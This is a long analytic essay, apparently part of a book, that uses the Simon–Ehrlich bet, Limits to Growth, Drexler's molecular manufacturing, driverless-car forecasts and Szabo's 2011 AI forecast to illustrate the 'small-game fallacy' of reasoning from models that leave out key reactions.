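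Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected a growing population to use up resources and raise their prices. Simon thought people would respond to shortages by innovating. He challenged Ehrlich in the journal *Social Science Quarterly* to choose any raw materials, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. The two sides put $200 on each metal. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

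The world's population grew by 800 million during the decade, according to Marketplace (2025), but all five metals became cheaper. Tin and tungsten prices fell by more than 60% and copper by more than 20%, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

On a $1,000 bet, that sum suggests that prices fell by 57.6%, but Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives the average fall as 36%, which fits the individual metals much better. The two figures are consistent if the bettors settled in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so $1,000 worth of metal would have cost about $1,580 in 1990 if its price had kept pace with inflation. It actually cost about $1,000, which is about 36% less.

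Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, recorded Ehrlich's reply that Simon was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013), Ehrlich's website says that he and his colleagues knew the five metals were not critical indicators and said so at the time. This is a weak excuse, because they chose the metals themselves.

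The comparison with the falling man does fit the detailed model of chromium, in which the price stays low for decades while mining technology keeps up with falling ore grades, and then rises very fast. Ten years of cheap chromium therefore neither contradict the model nor support it. A forecaster who expects low prices before a shortage can't use them to tell whether one is coming.

### Other decades

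Several researchers have asked whether Simon was lucky. Our World in Data compared each metal's price separately at the beginning and end of every decade since 1900, and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half of these bets. If the original bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have counted in Ehrlich's favor. McClintick and Emmett found in 2005 that Simon would have won bets on five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski looked at ten-year intervals between 1900 and 2007 and put Simon's win down to luck. Human Progress' *Luck or insight*, which defends Simon, describes their work as the most comprehensive of the studies that reached this conclusion.

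So Simon had some luck with the dates, because prices over ten years depend on a lot besides scarcity. For example, the copper price on the main US exchange was heading for a record average in 2025, and Flanagan reports that analysts attributed this mainly to tariff uncertainty.

Long-run prices are better evidence. After inflation, the five metals cost roughly the same now as in 1900, although the world produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Our World in Data also cites research that found no real trend in mineral prices since 1840. If prices have no long-run trend, each side should win about half the decades, which is what happened. When Simon issued his challenge, he claimed only that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, and for these metals he has been right. The record doesn't support the stronger claim that metals keep getting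 cheaper, which people often attribute to the bet.

### Scenarios, predictions and later data

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* say that its critics attack a prediction that is not in the book. Meadows and colleagues did write that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and that the timing of events in the standard run was not meaningful. They compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without knowing where or when. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, complains that many people still believe the book predicted that resources would run out by 1990, even though the turning points in its graphs all come after 2000.

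She is right about 1990. But *The Limits to Growth* also forecast that, without a major change in the system, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest." It says it used optimistic values wherever there was doubt.

The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow made the more serious criticism that World3 has no price mechanism to encourage substitution and new technology. Herrington replies that Solow expected scarcity to make the public demand higher taxes on scarce resources, and that this hasn't happened. Her reply doesn't address the main point, since a mining company needs only a high price to start exploring.

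The book has done better in comparisons with later data. In 2008, 2012 and 2014, Graham Turner compared world data with three of the original runs, and each time he found the standard run closest. Herrington used the 2004 revision of World3. She compared data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution, with four runs and counted how often each run came closest. A tie counted for every run involved. A run with very rapid technical progress came closest seven times, a run with doubled resources six times, the standard run four times, and a run in which society deliberately stabilizes itself three times.

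The doubled-resources run ends in collapse, while the rapid-progress run has only a moderate decline. Herrington found that the two hardly differ before 2020, so the data can't show which of them the world is following. Every comparison of this kind has the same problem, because all the runs contain decades of growth, and a model that reproduces those decades may still be wrong about what happens next. Meadows and colleagues claimed validity for their model only up to the point where growth ends.

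Resources are also the hardest part of the model to check. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the available data make it hard to test the model's assumptions about resources and pollution. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust the model's settings to fit about fifty years of data as closely as possible. This improved the fit by 18% compared with the standard run. It also raised the initial stock of resources by 30% and lengthened the delay before pollution does its damage from 20 years to more than 110. The adjusted model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run out.

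This support for the standard run is weaker than it sounds, because the team measured resources by fossil fuel consumption and left out metals entirely. Consumption is also a poor measure of how much fuel is left. Nebel and colleagues caution against relying on the timing of the peak. *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, a post on the blog The Seneca Effect, concludes that the adjusted model can provide only rough guidelines. Its writer had run the model to find out why the slump hadn't come.

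### Which claims the missing reactions overturned

An argument commits the small-game fallacy if one can name something it leaves out that changes its conclusion. Anyone who read the lifetimes of individual metals in *The Limits to Growth* as forecasts made this mistake, because they left out exploration, which changed the answer. For gold, the formula gives 9 years, or 29 with five times the reserves, but companies still mine plenty of gold.

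The collapse in the standard run is harder to judge. According to Herrington, Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, admitted in 2000 that resources, especially fossil fuels, had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed. He then expected pollution, mainly greenhouse gases, to end growth instead. More resources alone therefore don't prevent collapse in the model. Continuous technical progress helps much more. In the rapid-progress run of the 2004 version, technology improves by 4% a year, and the collapse becomes a moderate decline. But that run also requires the world to cut pollution by 48% between 2000 and 2040, which Herrington considers unrealistic. Whether steady progress overturns the forecast depends on how fast technology can improve, which can't be determined from the model.

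The basic point of *The Limits to Growth* about percentage growth still holds. Suppose miners could eventually extract all 5 billion tons of copper in the Geological Survey's estimate, including undiscovered deposits. The copper would last more than 200 years at today's rate of use, less than 90 if use grew by 1.8% a year, and about 52 if it grew by 4.6%. High prices can delay the point at which the copper runs out by slowing the growth in its use. Economic growth could continue even then, if people found ways to get more value out of each ton.

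Simon's argument doesn't extend to resources that nobody owns. Copper's owners make money when they find more of it or sell it to someone who needs it badly. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so no price rises as it fills with carbon dioxide unless a government imposes one. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, mostly the cost of pollution that buyers of the fuel don't pay, amount to 6.5% of the world's economic output. After losing, Ehrlich proposed a second bet, that temperatures would rise. Simon had offered to raise the stakes to $20,000 on any resources, but the two never agreed on terms. Simon died in 1998, and temperatures have risen considerably since then.

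## Molecular manufacturing and designs that cannot yet be tested

Critics of *The Limits to Growth* complained that it left out technologies nobody had invented. In the 1980s, the American engineer Eric Drexler began calculating what one such technology could do. He proposed machines that would build products by placing molecules exactly where they should react, and argued from known physics that the machines would work, although nobody could build one. In 2007, Szabo asked how far to trust such an argument.

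### Drexler's proposal

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they collide in the right way. Drexler wants a mechanical arm to press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the product, so that a bond forms only there. He calls this mechanosynthesis. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) explains how small devices would join molecules into components, and components into progressively larger systems.

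Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers" that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organization, that *Nanosystems* (1992) made a more conservative argument, for manufacturing systems that had fewer uses and worked with fewer input materials. *Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory with computers, conveyor belts and arms that each carry out about a million reactions a second.

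Even at that speed, the factory would need a huge number of arms. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. One arm that placed two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would take about 800 million years to place them all. Finishing in an hour would take about seven trillion arms. In practice only similar machines could make that many, so Drexler's factories have to be able to build more factories.

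Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering and describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. The designer chooses materials and mechanisms that physicists already understand and calculates what a machine made from them could do, whether or not anyone can make the parts today. The result is a lower bound on what future technology can do. Drexler's favorite precedent is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 how rockets could leave the Earth. Engineers of that time understood the physics of rockets but could not build large ones, according to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009).

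### What Szabo asked for

In *Falsifiable design*, a February 2007 post on his blog, Unenumerated, Szabo argues that consistency with physical law is far too weak a standard for judging designs, except in computer science and the simplest physics. Drugs that fail in clinical trials, for example, are all consistent with the laws of physics.

He takes patent law as the starting point for a better standard. An inventor must describe the invention well enough for another engineer in the field to build it. Building it may take a lot of money, but it must not take a research project or further inventions. Patent law also demands much more detail in chemistry and biology than in mechanics or software, because chemists and biologists are worse at predicting what will work. *Nanosystems* fails the requirement that others be able to build the invention from its description, since nobody has been able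 to build an assembler from it.

Szabo thinks the full requirement is too strict for decisions that look decades ahead, such as how to respond to climate change, so he relaxes it. The description only has to let another engineer run a series of experiments that would lead to a working invention if they succeeded and show that the design probably can't work if they failed. The designer has to list every assumption that nobody has tested in a laboratory and propose experiments to test it. Szabo says nobody should base an important decision on a design that lacks such a list.

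He was not especially hostile to Drexler. In a comment under the post, he suggested molecular manufacturing might be less uncertain than some renewable energy technologies, because it involved mostly "one big chemical uncertainty", mechanosynthesis, and the mechanical and software engineering around it was more predictable. In another essay, *Theoretical Applied Science*, he complained that false hopes of building assemblers soon distracted people from "the real value of Drexler's breakthroughs".

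*Falsifiable design* predates the term "small-game fallacy" by eight years and contains little about players or incentives, so treating it as an early version of the same idea is an interpretation. The two are similar because a design calculation is also a closed model. The designer lists the parts, forces and reactions, and the conclusion can be wrong because of a reaction that isn't on the list.

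### Why Apollo was easier to calculate

Szabo's example of a reliable calculation is the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon. Tsiolkovsky's equation shows why the basic physics was manageable:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass).

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometers per second that has to gain 9 kilometers per second must weigh about 20 times (e³) as much full as empty. Engineers can measure the exhaust speed on a test stand. Once the rocket is in space, almost nothing acts on it except gravity, so the list of relevant forces was close to complete, and astronomers had been checking the law of gravity against the planets for centuries.

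Szabo also treats scaling up rockets, from the small Redstone to the enormous Saturn, as a fairly small uncertainty. This understates the uncertainty, because combustion in the Saturn V's main engines was violently unstable at first, and engineers had to fix the instability largely by trial and error. Szabo does concede that whether anyone can build the engines is a separate question from whether the trajectory is right.

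He expects much more trouble when a design depends on new materials or new chemical reactions. A spacecraft's path depends on a few large forces, but two molecules pressed together can often react in several ways, and small energy differences determine which reaction happens.

### Drexler and Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his 2001 article in *Scientific American*, where he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that real fingers would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

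The two men debated this in four letters in Chemical & Engineering News, published as Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers for single atoms. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbors, so a machine only has to position the molecule.

Smalley then asked what would control the reaction instead. If it was something like an enzyme, he argued, the machine would need water, and living things can't make steel or silicon crystals in water. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. He said mechanical positioning would replace the liquid and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping reactive molecules apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose another product.

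In his last letter, Smalley insisted that any such system would need a liquid. He wrote that pushing molecules together usually produces a reaction other than the one you want, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions could be anything but "a very, very short list". He also said that Drexler had scared children with stories of self-replicating robots.

Smalley's point about the short list was good, because Drexler had supported his method with theory and comparisons with ordinary chemistry, but not with tests of the method itself. Smalley's claim about liquids was much weaker. As Drexler had pointed out, chemists already made diamond from vapor. In 2000, Hla and co-workers had also carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with a scanning tunneling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current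 between them. In a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US government's nanotechnology program, took a position between the two. It said that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated, and it compared his work to Tsiolkovsky's. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such factories could carry out, how fast they would run or how often errors would occur, and it recommended funding experiments linked to the theory. Szabo asked for something similar a year later. The physicist Richard Jones wrote in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published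 on Soft Machines, that Drexler's proposals do not obviously break physical laws but face practical difficulties.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now tested the point that Szabo singled out as uncertain. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two longtime advocates of molecular manufacturing. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, a December 2025 paper by Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers move a flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on another piece of silicon, whereas the usual microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. Each molecule serves both as the microscope's tip and as a tool that can add atoms to the chip or remove them.

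Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, on a silicon chip covered with hydrogen. They first removed two hydrogen atoms with pulses of voltage, which left two reactive spots. Another pulse removed an iodine atom protecting the carbon pair on the tool. They then lined up the tool with the reactive spots, switched off the voltage and brought the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter. The carbon bonded to the silicon, and when they pulled the surfaces apart, the pair's bond to the tool broke and the carbon stayed on the chip.

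They repeated the process to build two chains of four carbon atoms side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These are good results for chemistry that Smalley thought impossible without a liquid, and they support Drexler's reply that a designer can change the conditions. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues got the outcome they wanted only about 40–60% of the time on bare silicon, without the hydrogen. That limited them to about five steps when aiming for a particular structure.

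Blue and colleagues also give a good example of when to trust a calculation. When the tool pulls away, either its own bond to the carbon pair or the pair's new bond to the chip can break. They calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.213 and 5.184 electron volts, and cautioned that the difference of about half a percent was too small to predict the outcome with confidence. The tool can also keep the carbon and pull a silicon atom out of the chip. In one set of 197 attempts, it left carbon on the chip 107 times.

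They then designed a tool for removing silicon by replacing the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom and shortening the tool's legs. They calculated that these changes raised the strength of the tool's bond to 5.488 electron volts and made its margin over the bond to the chip about ten times as large. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The calculation was a good guide only when the difference between the two bond strengths was large.

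A factory needs far better reliability than this. If each step fails with probability p and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance that all four steps in the table succeed is about 70%. If each step succeeded 93% of the time, a hundred steps would all succeed about once in a thousand tries. A million steps would have an even chance of all succeeding only if the failure rate per step were below about 7 in 10 million, but 163 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. Drexler expects reliability like that of a computer's switches and plans to handle the remaining errors with redundancy, but nobody has shown either in a working system.

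Speed is a problem too. Oliver Hofmann, a physicist in Graz, told Nano Daily that a person needs several minutes to position one molecule with a scanning tunneling microscope. At five minutes each, Drexler's arms would be 300 million times as fast. Automation should help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. An earlier paper, *Artificial structures using reinforcement learning based matter manipulation*, describes software trained to move carbon monoxide molecules on copper. But sliding loosely held molecules across a metal surface is much easier than building a solid object bond by bond.

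Damian Allis, one of CBN's scientists, says in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on his website Somewhereville, that the company's results resolved the debate over feasibility. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* makes the more cautious claim that the experiments begin to answer whether machines can reliably control reactions by position. The more cautious claim seems right, because Smalley was wrong about liquids but few reactions have been demonstrated so far.

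### Possible, but by when?

Drexler can accept all of these gaps because his central claim is that such factories are possible, not that anyone will build one by a certain date. When Senator Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010, he answered that he could calculate the behavior of molecular machinery but not the rate of progress of a research program. He later said that the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*. Similarly, Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation was correct even though he could not have known that the first satellite would go up in 1957 or that a rivalry between two superpowers would pay for the Moon landing.

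A lower bound is also safer in an open world than most forecasts. People will invent things that Drexler never listed, but their inventions can't make his designs fail. Only an obstacle he missed can, such as a side reaction that no choice of conditions prevents. Szabo was therefore right to ask for a list of uncertainties, because it would show where such obstacles might be.

Szabo went too far, though, when he dismissed all untestable designs as nothing but "entertaining science fiction". Some can't be tested only because the instruments don't exist yet. In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded that the feasibility of Drexler's machines was "merely a best guess", but objected to calling the idea pseudoscience just because nobody had seen one. Szabo's rule is more useful for deciding how to spend money than for judging what is true.

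Advocates have not always kept to the lower bound. *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an article in MIT Technology Review, described the products as "a few decades away" and said that the necessary systems do not violate physical law, which does not show when they will be built. In *Drexler's Law*, published by Edge, Drexler proposed that technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law". This is a claim about what people will do, and it depends on whether anyone pays for the research. Bayesian Investor argues that universities have shown little interest and that venture capitalists are unlikely to finance it. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of advocates, the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to a working factory appeared only in 2025, 33 years after *Nanosystems*.

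Anyone who inferred a date from the physics committed the small-game fallacy, because the physics leaves out funders, who could easily change the answer by decades. Smalley's insistence on a liquid was a different error, because he had considered a robot arm working in a vacuum and was wrong about what it could do. It is still unclear whether Drexler committed the fallacy when he claimed that a molecular factory was possible, since nobody knows whether an unlisted obstacle would stop a complete one. Reloading the tools is one obvious candidate. In the carbon experiments, each tool delivers a single pair of atoms, and the researchers then move to a fresh molecule. A factory would have to reload or replace its tools about a million times a second.

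## Driverless cars on test courses and on public roads

Unlike complete molecular factories, driverless cars exist and can be tested, and engineers have been racing them since 2004. The early races covered only a small part of ordinary driving. Several companies then set dates by which their cars would handle the rest. When they missed those dates, some critics concluded that the cars would never work.

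### The Urban Challenge

On November 3, 2007, DARPA held a race called the Urban Challenge on the streets of a closed air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven robot cars had to drive about 85 kilometers with no driver and no remote control while obeying California's traffic rules. DARPA supplied 30 other cars with professional drivers to create traffic, and a chase vehicle with an emergency stop control followed each robot. The teams received a map of the roads two days before the race but learned their route only five minutes before the start.

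Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that six cars finished the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, three of them without human intervention. Their car, Boss, won in 4 hours and 10 minutes. Officials stopped another car moments before it would have driven into a building, and two others bumped into each other at low speed.

The course had no traffic lights, which the two best teams could not yet handle, according to *Self-Driving Cars* (2019). It also had no pedestrians or cyclists, according to *Autonomous Driving* (2014). Chris Urmson, the Boss team's director of technology, thought pedestrians would be harder to predict than vehicles. In Washington Technology's *Pedal to the metal* (2008), he pointed out that a car can only go where its wheels point, but a person can leap sideways.

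Even this simplified world surprised the engineers. During qualifying, Boss backed off a curb, raised a cloud of dust, registered the dust as a solid obstacle and spent about a minute turning its wheels back and forth. Just before the final, its satellite receivers stopped working, probably because of interference from a giant television screen near the starting line. Urmson and colleagues warned that it is too easy to "teach to the test" and build cars that pass reliably but can't handle varied conditions.

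### Four forecasts

The table lists four forecasts from the following years.

| Forecast | Promise | Position when the date came |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected residents of the Phoenix area could ride, with an employee at the wheel |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of fully driverless cars in ride services in 2021 | Ford had no such car; its partner Argo AI was testing rides with safety drivers |
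| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis; some customers were trying software that they had to supervise |

Brin's forecast is the hardest to score. He said you could "count on one hand" the years until people could experience the technology, but Mountain View Voice (2012) also reported that he expected employees to test the cars within a year and the public to get them "several years after that". Google's project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, began offering the general public rides with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after he spoke.

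Ford made a much more specific promise, that its car would have no steering wheel and no pedals (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). In October 2022, Ford announced that it was closing Argo AI. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat.

Executives also have reasons to sound confident. In the press release that contained its forecast, reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford also announced a $75 million investment in a sensor maker and a plan to double its Silicon Valley staff. Musk made his forecast at an event for investors, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion the following month. A bold date can attract money and engineers even if it is wrong, and anyone who treats it purely as information overlooks that incentive.

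### Why the dates slipped

Most of the delay came from situations that are individually rare but common as a group. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once per million miles on average. Together they come up once every 1,000 miles, so a car on the 53-mile Urban Challenge course would have had about a 5% chance of meeting even one. The expected number of kinds that a test fleet has still not met after D million miles is

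1,000 × e^(−D).

After a million miles, the engineers still haven't seen about 370 kinds of situation, and the fleet meets one of them about every 2,700 miles. After five million miles, about seven kinds are left, and the fleet meets one about every 150,000 miles. Human drivers crash about once every 250,000 miles, based on the rate in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The real problem is worse than this example because some situations occur far less than once in a million miles, and road builders and vehicle makers keep creating new ones.

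People also react to the cars. Urmson and colleagues described driving as a social activity in which people use eye contact, hand gestures and small changes in speed to show what they will do. They hoped people would adapt to the robots and saw signs of this in their tests. But some people adapted in ways that no test course included. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilize a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood.

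Changing the law also took time. According to SFBay (2012), when California's governor signed the state's driverless-car law at Google that year, a reporter asked who would get the ticket if such a car ran a red light. A rule that lets the state's police issue a notice to the manufacturer took effect only in July 2026. The 2012 law still required a human at the wheel during tests, and California did not start taking applications to test without one until April 2018. By then Brin's five years had passed, so Google could not have offered the public driverless rides in its home state on time even with perfect software.

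### The Cruise accident

A crash involving a Cruise robotaxi shows how a rare situation and an outside stake can combine. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

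Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most collisions, but Cruise's software wrongly classified this one as a side impact and did not recognize that a person was under the car. The company recalled 950 cars to correct the problem with a software update.

Cruise's relations with regulators were harder to repair. Its employees played a video of the accident in meetings with officials but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection spoiled some of the showings. On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending about $10 billion on it. A forecast based only on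 crashes per mile would not have predicted how Cruise failed.

### Making the world smaller

Waymo dealt with the open world partly by restricting the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive themselves. Engineers call this set of conditions the car's operational design domain. A company can choose a domain where its list of situations the car may encounter is nearly complete, and expand the domain as the list grows.

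Urmson and colleagues recommended two of the main shortcuts in 2008. Since city streets seldom change shape, a car can carry a detailed map and only has to work out where it is on the map. It can also ask a person for help when it gets stuck. They estimated that Boss might have asked for help three times during the race and finished about 15 minutes sooner. Claims Journal's *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars* (2012) reported that Google's cars were already using information collected by manually driven cars. Urmson had joined Google by then, and sat in the driver's seat on the governor's demonstration ride.

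Remote help works best where a car that needs it can stop and wait. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway, which is probably one reason Waymo was slow to offer freeway rides. It began offering them in California in November 2025, after years of testing.

Waymo quickly widened its cars' operating limits in 2026. In July it was preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). In August a state regulator let it expand in California (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In September it started opening rides to the public in three of those four cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five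 markets (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Freeways remained the exception, as Waymo had allowed its cars on them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### Waymo's record in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from statistically comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

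Those are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, looked at roughly 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot reported. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

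So Waymo's cars are very probably safer than human drivers in the places where they operate. But their record is too short to show whether they cause fewer deaths, since at the national average rate, 270 million miles of driving would include only three or four. The results also come from roads and conditions that Waymo chose, with remote staff available to help, so they can't show how the cars would do on every road people use. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the cars may now differ from those that drove many of those miles.

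Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that hurts no one. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. No one was hurt, but on November 11 the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from California's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept running on city streets. It had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and gradually resumed them from late July, but its corrections had not solved the problem.

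Road construction can make a correct map wrong overnight. In 2008, Urmson and colleagues identified this as a problem for future work, writing that cars would need to detect automatically when a road no longer matched its map.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on November 6 (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations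 came after the company said it had fixed the problem, which shows that an update for a particular situation doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it.

### Late, but possible

Anyone who took the Urban Challenge as proof that driverless taxis were a few years away committed the small-game fallacy. The race left out pedestrians, traffic lights and nearly all of the rare situations that occur on public roads, and having to handle them delayed driverless taxis by a decade or more. The Boss team avoided this mistake in its paper by naming most of the omissions.

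The executives are harder to judge. They knew about pedestrians and permits, and Musk said in his forecast that regulators would not approve robotaxis everywhere. If they identified the right obstacles and misjudged how many years those would take to overcome, they made an ordinary mistake. But nobody in 2016 could have listed every rare situation, and a firm date makes sense only if the unlisted ones are few or easy to handle.

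Some sceptics made the opposite mistake. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle to take over, because it was hard to imagine a set of rules that could reproduce what a driver does. Three years later, robots in the Urban Challenge's qualifying round had to turn across moving traffic. It was the hardest part for many of them, but in eight days of testing only one of them hit a traffic car. Levy and Murnane had left out software that tracks other cars, predicts their paths and compares possible moves without a separate rule for every situation.

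Failed tests are just as easy to overinterpret as successful ones. In DARPA's first desert race, in 2004, no car got past 5% of the 142-mile course. A year later, five cars finished a similar 131-mile course, as Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team, recalled in Communications of the ACM. In October 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". By then, Waymo had been carrying the public around the Phoenix suburbs without drivers for two years.

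A narrower sceptical claim has held up better: no company yet sells a car that can drive itself anywhere a competent person could, in any weather and without help. Reimer prefers to call Waymo's cars "highly automated" because of the people behind the scenes, and thinks they need to become "magnitudes safer" than human drivers for the service to expand. An 82% reduction makes them between five and six times as safe by Waymo's measure, which is less than one order of magnitude.

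## Szabo's 2011 forecast that general AI would lose to specialised software

Szabo's doubts about AI were much broader than Levy and Murnane's doubt that software could manage a left turn. In 2011 he wrote a blog essay against the idea of a "Singularity", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass people, and he defended the essay at length against readers in the comments. He expected AI to arrive as a huge number of specialised programs, and thought no general-purpose program could compete with them. He commits the small-game fallacy in part of his argument, four years before he named it.

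### What Szabo claimed

Szabo based his forecast on economics. People have been handing mental work to machines for centuries, one piece at a time, starting with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each had its own burst of rapid progress, but intelligence in general did not. He expected this to continue because modern economies depend on an extreme division of labor. Even if someone built a general intelligence, he wrote, specialised machines "would soundly beat it in the marketplace". In the comments he imagined quadrillions of kinds of specialised software doing nearly all intellectual work, while people lived off their shares or worked in sports and nail salons, where customers want a human being.

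Szabo also thought machine learning worked well only on a narrow range of problems. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a set of designs, score the results and keep the best. To score a design such as a circuit automatically, the computer has to simulate it. Electronics and simple mechanics are easy to simulate, but computers can't accurately simulate most of the world. By Szabo's count, John Koza, a pioneer of the method, had found about twenty useful inventions in twenty years, mostly circuits.

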